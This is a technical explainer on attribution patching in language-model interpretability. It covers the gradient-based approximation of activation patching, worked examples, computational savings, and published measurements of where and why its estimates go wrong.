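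The close agreement for heads is also weaker evidence for additivity than it looks, because the total effects on those test sentences were only 0.12 to 1.05, and small proportional changes nearly add up even when they combine by multiplication. So whether additivity is a reasonable assumption depends on the metric and the effect sizes as well as the model.

Two redundant nodes violate additivity on any metric, because patching both breaks a behaviour that patching either one alone leaves intact. A block containing both has a large effect, but when its nodes are tested one by one, no single node accounts for it.

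### Many prompt pairs

Most of these methods need new runs for every prompt pair. Greedy selection compares heads by their average effect over the dataset, and ACDC measures the average divergence over all the prompts before deciding on each edge. Kramár and colleagues note that the number of runs for Blocks and Hierarchical also grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The halving search that took 24 runs on one pair would take 2,880 on 120 pairs and 24,000 on 1,000.

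Subsampling scales better because it can draw a new prompt pair with each new set of nodes. Its averages then cover the whole distribution of prompts, and 10,000 runs may be enough whether there is one pair or 1,000. Subsampling needs more runs if effects vary widely between pairs, because that variation adds noise to the estimate.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to save runs while still patching nodes individually. The method alternates between testing every node on a single prompt pair and testing the most promising nodes on all the pairs. With 4,096 nodes and 120 pairs, the first phase takes 4,096 runs, and testing the top 34 nodes in the second phase takes about as many again. Testing every node on every pair would take 491,520 runs. The method works best for nodes that have a large effect on many pairs, because the first phase could easily miss a node that matters only for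 one name.

Kramár and colleagues are less confident in gradients for coarse mediators such as whole layers, so they suggest ordinary patching for these if there is enough compute. If there isn't, they suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and subsampling for many pairs, though they didn't test either method on mediators that coarse. They experimented on attention heads and neurons in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The grouped methods found the most important nodes in fewer runs than patching every node in random order, but attribution patching needed even fewer.

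## How does attribution patching estimate every effect at once?

Attribution patching needs fewer runs because it estimates the effect of each patch without carrying it out. The estimate is how steeply the metric changes with an activation, multiplied by how much the patch would change that activation. One backward pass gives the slopes for every node at once.

### The formula

Take one node on the base prompt. Let $a$ be its activation there, and let $M(a)$ be the metric when the node has that activation and the model computes everything after it as usual. A patch changes the activation by $\delta$, its source value minus its base value, so the exact effect is

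$$M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Finding $M(a + \delta)$ directly takes another run of the model. A Taylor expansion approximates it from the behaviour of $M$ at the base activation:

$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ contains one slope for each coordinate of the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops everything after it:

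$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M(a).$$

A neuron's activation is a single number, so its estimated effect is the change in that number times the slope. A head's output is a vector, so its estimated effect is the sum of each coordinate's change times that coordinate's slope.

Nanda argues in *Attribution Patching* that a linear approximation of the model is reasonable because a well-designed patch is a small, local change. The two prompts differ in one detail and the patch alters one activation, so the approximation may give about the same result as the model.

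A node gets a large score only if its activation differs between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "The keys on the table", which takes the verb "are", and "The key on the table", which takes "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without influencing the verb, so their $\delta$ is large but their gradient is near zero. Other neurons may influence the verb but respond identically to both nouns, so their $\delta$ is zero.

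### A worked example

Suppose the metric is $M = h_1^2 + 3h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of two neurons. On the base prompt, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, so $M = 1 + 6 = 7$. The gradient is $(2h_1, 3)$, which is $(2, 3)$ at the base activations. The table compares the estimate with the exact effect for patches of different sizes.

| Patch | $\delta$ | Exact effect | Estimate | Error |
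|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ from 1 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| $h_1$ from 1 to 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| $h_1$ from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $h_1$ from 1 to 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $h_2$ from 2 to 10 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

For $h_1$, the exact effect is $(1 + \delta)^2 - 1 = 2\delta + \delta^2$ and the estimate is $2\delta$, so the error is $\delta^2$. Doubling the patch quadruples the error. The error also grows as a share of the exact effect, from 9% when $\delta = 0.2$ to 50% when $\delta = 2$. The metric is linear in $h_2$, so that estimate is exact for a patch of any size.

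Most functions in a real network are more complicated than a straight line or a simple square. If the function is smooth, the error for a small patch is close to the second-order term, which also grows with the square of $\delta$. For larger patches, higher-order terms affect the error too. The error therefore depends on both the size of the patch and how nonlinear the function is. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives strong nonlinearity later in the network as a reason the estimate can be unreliable.

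### Why one backward pass is enough

The backward pass computes the slopes at all nodes together. It starts from the metric and reuses each gradient to compute the gradients at earlier nodes. Finding the slopes by nudging each node's activation slightly and rerunning the model would take one run per node, as many as activation patching needs.

To see how, suppose both neurons in the example depend on an earlier node $g$, with $h_1 = g$ and $h_2 = 2g$, and that $g = 1$ on the base prompt. The backward pass first finds the gradients at $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are 2 and 3. It then multiplies each by the rate at which that neuron changes with $g$ and adds the results:

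$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial g} = 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 8.$$

If $g$ depended on an earlier node, the backward pass would use the 8 in the same way. It doesn't need to trace each route from each node to the output separately, even though the number of routes grows very quickly with depth.

The gradient at $g$ still accounts for all of those routes, as it must to approximate activation patching, where the model recomputes everything after the patched node. Patching $g$ to 1.2 changes $h_1$ to 1.2 and $h_2$ to 2.4, which raises the metric from 7 to 8.64. The exact effect is 1.64, and the estimate is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

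One set of gradients works for every node because each single-node test starts from the same unpatched base run. Each exact test needs its own run because each patch changes the later activations differently.

Attribution patching keeps the gradients with respect to activations, which training has to compute to get the weight gradients but normally discards.

The saving requires the metric to be a single number. A researcher who wants scores for two metrics, such as the logit difference and the probability of the right answer, needs a backward pass for each.

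### The procedure

For one prompt pair, the whole calculation takes four steps.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the activation of every node.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, store the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run the backward pass from the metric on the base prompt, and store the gradient at every node.
4. For each node, subtract the base activation from the source activation, multiply by the gradient coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.

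In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, with $n$ for the node and $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, step 4 computes

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{source}}) - n(x_{\text{base}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x_{\text{base}})}.$$

The subtraction requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so Han and colleagues excluded pairs that differed in length. The gradient has to come from the base prompt, whether that prompt is clean or corrupted.

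With many prompt pairs, a researcher repeats the steps for each one and averages the scores. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. A node that scores +0.5 on one pair and −0.5 on another then averages 0.5, while averaging the signed scores would give zero and make the node look irrelevant. Han and colleagues add up signed scores instead, because they want neurons that consistently support the right answer.

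Step 4 needs no further runs, so a researcher can use the same three passes to score neurons instead of heads, or heads at single positions instead of whole heads. A head's score over all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, but scores from different layers do not simply add up.

### What it saves

Nanda estimates the saving for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and each head handles 64 of them, so there are 25 heads in a layer and 1,200 in total. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes

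$$1{,}200 \times 100 = 120{,}000 \text{ runs}.$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. The speed-up is therefore about 120,000 / 4 = 30,000 times. Four may be slightly too high, since about half the work of an ordinary backward pass goes into computing the gradients of the weights, which attribution patching doesn't need.

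The saving is greater for finer mediators. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, or about 31 million neuron nodes on the same prompt, so attribution patching would be nearly 8 million times faster than patching each node separately. For Chinchilla, exhaustively patching the neurons on one prompt pair would take around two-thirds of the computation used to train the model, while attribution patching would still take the equivalent of about four forward passes. The number of multiplications in step 4 grows with the number of nodes, but they take negligible computation compared with the passes.

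Memory use is a more serious problem. Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations would fill about 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. The calculation needs the source activations, the base activations and the gradients, which together would fill about 16 gigabytes. The backward pass also needs other intermediate values from the base run, which a search that uses only forward passes can discard.

Nanda concedes that comparing attribution patching with an exhaustive search is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would search more efficiently. They could first patch each head at all positions at once, then test single positions only for the heads that matter. If 20 heads passed the first stage, this would take 1,200 + 20 × 100 = 3,200 runs, and the speed-up from attribution patching would fall from 30,000 to 800. This two-stage search could miss a head whose effects at two positions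 cancel, but 3,200 runs of GPT-2 XL is quite feasible. For heads in a model of this size, attribution patching is therefore more of a convenience than a necessity. It is much harder to replace when the candidates are neurons or edges.

The number of passes grows with the number of prompt pairs. The 120 IOI pairs from the earlier example would take the equivalent of 480 forward passes, while patching every neuron node of GPT-2 small on the same pairs would take about 62 million runs.

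### Scoring edges

The same approximation works for edges. Suppose the output of an upstream component $u$ enters the input of a downstream component $v$. Each component's input is the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching only this edge changes the input of $v$ by the change in the output of $u$. The estimate multiplies that change by the gradient at the input of $v$:

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(u(x_{\text{source}}) - u(x_{\text{base}})\big) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M.$$

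The gradient here must include only the influence that passes through $v$. Nanda suggests imagining a separate copy of the residual stream that only $v$ reads. We then take the gradient with respect to that copy. An attention head needs three copies, one each for its query, key and value inputs.

For example, suppose a patch changes two coordinates of a head's output by (0.2, −0.1), and only two later components receive that output. If the gradient at the first component's input is (3, 1), the edge from the head to that component scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the gradient at the second component's input is (1, 4), the edge to that component scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The head's own score is the sum of these two opposing effects, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

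A researcher can calculate all these products after the same two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each product involves 768 coordinates, so the total is about 25 million multiplications at each token position. That is about a fifth of the work of a forward pass through the model, which has 124 million parameters. Each extra edge requires one more product instead of another run. Nanda expects the linear approximation to work well for edges because patching a single path is a very small change.

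*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces edge attribution patching, a method that uses these scores to find circuits. It averages the absolute score of each edge over many prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out: IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task. On average, edge attribution patching recovered those circuits better than ACDC. They also ranked edges by their exact effects, but only on the documentation task, because this took too much compute on GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is a rough test. They also say that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.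 That seems too pessimistic, since ACDC tests each edge about once and the number of edges grows only quadratically. Edge attribution patching still takes far less compute, because it needs only a fixed number of passes.

Attribution patching can't score edges with every metric that ACDC can use. ACDC's usual metric, KL divergence, is zero on the base run, where nothing has been patched, and it can never be negative, so zero is its minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero. Similarly, if $h_1$ starts at 0 in the worked example, patching it to 3 has an exact effect of 9 but an estimated effect of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

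### From pruning to patching

The approximation is older than attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues trace it to Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017. Molchanov and colleagues wanted to prune image-recognition networks, deleting the parts that contribute least so that the networks run faster. Testing every deletion exactly would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each one would change the training loss.

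Deleting a part means setting its activation to zero, so the patch is $\delta = -a$ and the estimate is $-a \cdot \nabla M(a)$. In the worked example, the estimate for deleting $h_2$ matches the exact effect of −6, but the estimate for deleting $h_1$ is −2 when the exact effect is −1. Michel, Levy and Neubig applied a score of this kind to attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), and Conmy and colleagues later compared ACDC with gradient-based methods that included a version of it.

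Attribution patching replaces the zero with an activation from a second prompt, so it is selective in the same way as activation patching. A neuron that helps the model recognise English could get a high pruning score on the IOI sentence but an attribution patching score close to zero. The pruning score is more useful for making the model smaller, and the patching score is more useful for learning how this model chooses between "Mary" and "John".

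Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in February and March 2022, while working with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. He credits Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. He knew of many earlier methods that used gradients to explain a network's output, but none that focused on approximating the small counterfactual changes of activation patching. He later published the work as an incomplete project and presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers would then test more rigorously.

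### Predicting an intervention without making one

Mueller and colleagues note that a "causal method" in interpretability generally means one that intervenes on part of the model or on its inputs. Attribution patching compares two inputs but never overwrites an activation inside the model, so its scores for individual nodes are technically not causal measurements, although activation patching would measure the same quantities causally.

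Attribution scores are more than correlations because the gradient is the rate at which the metric would change under a very small intervention on the node, and the backward pass calculates that rate from the model's own equations. A node with no influence on the metric has a gradient of zero and so gets a score of zero, whereas a probe can find information that the model never uses. The uncertainty comes from extrapolating from a very small intervention to the full patch.

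Researchers still use attribution patching when exact patching would require too many tests. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes gradient-based scores for individual neurons among its benchmarks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a variant that averages several gradients, because this variant can score all components at once.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on models that take both images and text. Their metric was the strength of a learned feature inside the model, such as one for "on top of". Most researchers instead use a number read from the final output. They scored attention heads by comparing a run on the original image with a run in which an average embedding replaced the visual tokens, and they tried each run as the base.

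The choice of base can change the estimate considerably. In the worked example, moving $h_1$ from 1 to 3 has an estimated effect of 4 and an exact effect of 8, while moving it from 3 back to 1 has an estimated effect of −12 and an exact effect of −8. Batra and colleagues found that the top heads were largely the same in both directions. This is some evidence that the ranking is reliable, but the estimates in both directions can still miss the same head.

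Han and colleagues applied the method to neurons on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether language models use separate groups of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as the human brain seems to use separate networks of regions. They scored every MLP neuron at the final token of the prompt, on 46 tasks and in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

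By these figures, each model had at least 1.3 million neurons with positive scores. Most tasks had around 1,000 prompt pairs, so patching just those neurons one at a time would have taken more than a billion runs for a single task. Attribution patching took the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes.

On average, the selected sets shared 12.9% of their neurons when two tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. These sets were estimates of which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues tested them by intervening on the model. They took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model worked on a second task, replaced their activations with the values from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains.

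This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the tasks and that their effects are fairly specific to a domain. But each intervention patched more than a thousand neurons together, so it could not confirm the scores of individual neurons. It also could not reveal an important neuron that attribution patching had ranked too low to be selected.

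## Where do the estimates go wrong, and by how much?

Attribution patching is exact when the metric depends linearly on a node's activation, but real networks are not linear. For a typical attention head or neuron output, the error is a few per cent. The error is much larger for some other kinds of node, and often for the heads with the largest effects, which are usually the ones researchers are looking for.

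### What the first-order term leaves out

The error $E$ is the exact effect minus the estimate. Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \|\delta\|^3}{6}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the base activation. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the metric's slope along coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ changes. To get $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, we multiply each entry by the patch's changes in those two coordinates and add up the products. This quadratic term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch.

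The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ is the rest of the error, and $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the patch. The constant $L_3$ limits how fast $H$ changes, so at a distance $r$ from the base activation along the patch, $H$ can differ from its starting value by at most $L_3 r$.

Suppose the metric is $M = h^3$ for a single neuron, with $h = 1$ on the base prompt. Patching $h$ to 2 has an exact effect of 8 − 1 = 7. The estimate is 3, the quadratic term is 3, and the remainder is 1. Patching $h$ to 1.1 instead has an exact effect of 0.331, the sum of an estimate of 0.3, a quadratic term of 0.03 and a remainder of 0.001. Making the patch one-tenth as long makes the quadratic term 100 times smaller and the remainder 1,000 times smaller. The second derivative is $6h$, so $L_3 = 6$ and the bound on the remainder is $\delta^3$, which equals the actual remainder in both cases.

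In a real network, this bound applies to one node on one prompt pair, and only along the straight line between the base and source activations. Each node and prompt pair has its own $L_3$. The metric must also be smooth along that line, so the bound doesn't cover patches that cross the corner of a function such as ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and increases linearly for positive ones.

More importantly, nobody knows $L_3$ in advance, and finding it would require examining $H$ along the whole line. Even a rough estimate takes several forward and backward passes with the node's activation set partway between its two values, whereas a single forward pass would give the exact effect. The formula therefore helps explain errors, but it can't guarantee that an unchecked estimate is accurate.

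Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ for every head in two models on 20 prompts by computing $H\delta$ at the start, middle and end of the line. The resulting bound held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. A bound using the true $L_3$ would always hold, so the estimate must have been too low in the other cases. The failures in GPT-2 small were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of $L_3$ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last layer. The bound was also loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 small and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

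### Saturation

A function is saturated where its curve is almost flat. The gradient there is close to zero, so attribution patching gives a low score even if the patch moves the activation to a point where the function's value is very different.

Attention weights often saturate. A head converts its comparison scores into weights with a function called softmax. If only one score changes, the weight on that position is

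$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. At $s = 6$ the head gives the position 99.8% of its attention, and at $s = -2$ it gives 11.9%. The table compares the exact change in the weight with the gradient's estimate.

| Patch to $s$ | Exact change in weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
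| −2 to 6 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.500 | 2.000 |

In the first row, the head loses most of its attention to the position, but the estimate is about 45 times too small. The second row swaps the base and source prompts, and the estimate is only 4% too low because the curve is steeper at −2. Swapping doesn't help when both ends are saturated, as in the third and fourth rows. In the last row, the estimate is four times too high because the patch starts on the steep part of the curve and ends on a flat part. A change that large is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

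Nanda expected attribution patching to work well when attention weights change moderately, for example from 0.3 to 0.7, and badly when an important weight starts very close to zero or one. The same formula supports this. For a change from 0.3 to 0.7, the estimate is 0.356, which is 11% below the exact change of 0.4.

The quadratic term explains little of the error in the first row of the table. The curvature at $s = 6$ is close to zero, like the slope, and the quadratic term is only −0.079. Adding it to the estimate gives −0.098, still far from the true effect of −0.878. Almost all the error is in the remainder, so the error can be large even when the slope and curvature at the base activation are small.

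Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B. Their base prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, and their source prompt asked the same about Beijing. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads, then compared each of these nodes' rank by exact effect with its rank by estimated effect. Many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked much too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed attention. When they recalculated the attention weights exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the model, many of these false negatives disappeared, which is good evidence that saturation had caused them.

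Other parts of the calculation can saturate too. GELU, the nonlinear function in the MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia, is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, and the log-probability of the right answer is almost flat when the model is already confident. Suppose only two answers are possible, and a patch lowers the logit difference from 7 to −1. The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.31, but the estimate from its gradient is a fall of 0.007. The logit difference doesn't have this problem, since it is linear in the final logits. Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability and note that the logit difference might favour attribution patching.

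### Cancellation

A node can affect the output by several routes, and attribution patching adds up its estimates for all of them. If two routes have large effects in opposite directions, a small error in one can be large compared with the total.

Kramár and colleagues divide a node's exact effect into a direct part, which reaches the output without passing through any later layer, and an indirect part, which passes through at least one. (Pearl's term "indirect effect" covers both, because it refers to the input's effect through the node.) Suppose the direct part is 1.00 and the indirect part is −0.90, so the exact effect is 0.10. If attribution patching gets the direct part right but makes the indirect part 10% too large, the estimate is

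$$1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01.$$

A 10% error in one part has made the total ten times too small. A 10% error in the other direction would give 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, nearly twice the exact effect. Cancellation can therefore make a node look more or less important than it is, but a researcher could miss the node only when its effect is underestimated.

To test this explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its exact effect, a ratio that is 10 in the example above. They used neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, including the three worst false negatives that a remedy for cancellation had corrected. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that have any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so the ratio can't show whether its low score came from two indirect routes cancelling each other.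 Three neurons are also weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Cancellation also seems to depend on the prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that their remedy helped less when they averaged over a distribution of prompt pairs, presumably because the two parts nearly cancel on only some of them.

Nanda describes a related case involving GPT-2 small's backup heads, which change their attention and take over when a name mover head stops working. Over the full patch, several nonlinear changes in a backup head can roughly cancel out, so the exact effect is small. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the start, before the changes cancel, and so may give the head a high score. This score misestimates the exact effect, but it draws attention to a head that matters when another one fails.

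### Large patches

In the John and Mary example, Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching for many kinds of node in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and of every MLP except the first. They were bad for the first MLP and the residual stream, although the residual stream estimates still showed roughly which positions and layers mattered. Nanda reports these results as scatter plots, without a numerical error for each kind of node.

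Layer normalisation is part of the problem with the residual stream. The model rescales the stream vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, and again before computing the final logits. The effect of a patch therefore depends on its size relative to the whole stream. A single head usually contributes a small part of that vector, but patching the stream replaces all of it.

An example with a two-coordinate stream shows what goes wrong. Suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the metric is the first normalised coordinate minus the second. The stream is (10, 0) on the base prompt and (0, 10) on the source prompt, so patching it changes the metric from 1 to −1, an exact effect of −2. The gradient of the normalisation is zero along the stream's current direction, because a very small change in that direction alters only the stream's length. The estimate therefore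 includes the second coordinate's rise from 0 to 10 but not the first's fall from 10 to 0, and comes to −1, half the exact effect.

Now suppose a single head adds (0, 1) to the same base stream. The exact effect is −0.104 and the estimate is −0.100, an error of about 4%. This helps explain why layer normalisation made attribution patching of the residual stream less accurate near the final layer than Nanda had expected. He had expected it to work almost perfectly there because the rest of the model is nearly linear.

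A large activation can also contain several features whose effects depend on each other. Suppose the metric is $M = xy$, and a patch changes both $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 1. Before the patch, the slope for each variable is the other's value, 0, so the estimate is 0. The whole error comes from the entries of $H$ that pair $x$ with $y$, and it arises only because one node contains both features. If they were separate nodes, patching either one alone would have no effect, and the estimate of 0 would be correct.

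The estimates may go wrong for a different reason at the first MLP of GPT-2 small. Nanda thinks this layer mainly extends the token embedding, and that later layers use its output instead of the embedding. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and training never required the model to handle activations between those of two tokens. A linear estimate of the effect of replacing one token's activation with another's may therefore be inaccurate.

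Zhang and Wang report errors for several kinds of node. In most tests, they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random one. The table gives the median relative error.

| Node | Models | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% to 7.4% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4.3% to 6.2% |
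| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 32.8% to 35.4% |
| Output of a whole MLP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42.1% to 45.4% |

These figures agree with Nanda's results for heads and the residual stream, but the estimates for whole MLPs are much worse than Nanda's scatter plots suggest. The model and prompts were different, so it isn't clear how well attribution patching works for whole layers in general. Kramár and colleagues did not test nodes this coarse.

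Dividing the residual stream into learned features makes each patch smaller. Zhang and Wang did this for two layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. About 2,500 features in each layer had a measurable exact effect. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors of scale, since it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the right size. But it does suggest that the estimates ranked the most important features of those two layers roughly correctly.

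The size of the patch may matter more than whether the two prompts are closely matched. Kramár and colleagues also patched between two unrelated passages of ordinary text, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important heads and neurons there than on carefully matched prompts.

### Errors on the heads with the largest effects

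Medians over all nodes mostly describe unimportant nodes, because most nodes are unimportant. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang therefore also measured the error on the five heads with the largest exact effects. They call this the top-5 relative error:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} |\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i|}{\max_j \Delta_j - \min_j \Delta_j},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the exact effect of head $i$, $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is its estimate, and the denominator is the range of exact effects over all heads. Suppose the top five heads have effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the lowest effect of any head is 0. If the estimates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the average error is 0.16 and the top-5 relative error is 16%.

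They tested six models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B with 9 billion, on three tasks. For IOI they swapped the names. For Greater-Than and factual completion they replaced the third token with a random one. They measured the log-probability of the correct token, using between 35 and 280 prompts for each combination of model and task. The table shows the errors for the fourteen combinations.

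| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | not tested | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | not tested | 60.8% |

The lowest error for attribution patching, 7.4% on the Greater-Than task, is the least reliable figure. The task requires a two-digit number that is a single token, and Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers in two. They still report the 7.4%, but leave out most of the corrected methods for this task. The next lowest error is 14.8%.

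At the high end, an error of 68.7% may be no better than no estimate at all, since giving every head a score of zero in the example with five heads would produce an error of 66%. The task seems to matter more than the size of the model. Errors on IOI are similar for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 65 times larger. Errors on factual completion are at least twice as high as those on IOI in every model tested on both.

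On factual prompts, the highest estimates also often belong to the wrong heads. On average, the five heads with the highest estimates included 1.6 of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 2.4 in Gemma-2-2B and 2.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. On IOI, the averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.4 across the four models with published figures.

Averaging over prompts gives a better ranking. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over all the prompts for a task and compared the resulting order with the exact one, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The value of $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. If there are no ties, attribution patching put about 68% and 86% of head pairs in the right order, respectively. Gemma-2-2B's error on the same factual task was 51.7%, so the estimates can rank heads fairly well without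 being close to the exact effects.

Attribution patching can miss an important head even when its overall ranking is good. On 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, it placed 19 of the 20 most important heads in its own top 20. The one it missed was head 4.11, which belongs to the published IOI circuit. The head's exact effect was 0.765, but its estimate was 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small. It ranked 7th by exact effect and 27th by estimate, so a researcher who knew that the circuit had 26 heads and took the 26 highest estimates would have missed it.

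The errors seem to be concentrated in a small number of heads. For Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the median error over all heads was 4.1%, while the top-5 relative error was 68.7%. These measures have different denominators, but the gap is probably much too wide for that to explain it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found a similar concentration in a small example on GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors on another, and in the same direction. Errors of this kind would not average out over more prompts, unlike the cancellation errors in Pythia-12B.

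### Which nonlinearity causes the error?

Kramár and colleagues attribute false negatives to cancellation and to nonlinear functions next to the node, such as the attention softmax when the node is a query or key. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the whole downstream network responds to the patch, and that local curvature is the wrong thing to examine.

The main evidence is a comparison of two second derivatives for MLP neurons in three families of models. One is the curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's input, which includes the effects of all later computation in the network. The other is the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function. The first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the second alone gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

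This comparison doesn't separate the two causes as well as it seems to. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $f(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f)\,f''(z) + M''(f)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $M'(f)$, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The second term comes from curvature downstream of the neuron. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone, leaving out $M'(f)$.

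Suppose the network after the neuron is linear, so the second term is zero and all the error is local. Two neurons both have $f''(z) = 0.5$, but the slopes after them are 3 and −10. The metric's curvature is then 1.5 and −5, which is 3 and 10 times the local value in magnitude. The ratio can therefore be large and the correlation low even when the neuron's own function causes the entire error. The missing slope may also explain the 750% error, because $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$ describes a change in the neuron's output rather than in the metric.

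The error figures in the same paper provide a better test. The true effect of patching a neuron is the same before or after its nonlinear function, because giving the neuron its source input also gives it its source output. The rest of the network is the same in both cases too. But in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of the estimates was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, so the neuron's own function must account for most of the difference. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the function for this reason.

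Results for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M also suggest that the neurons' own nonlinear function can cause much of the error. When Zhang and Wang used the raw logit of the right answer as the metric, the error before that function was 33.3%. The only other nonlinear step between those neurons and the logit is the final layer normalisation, so there was very little downstream network to cause the error.

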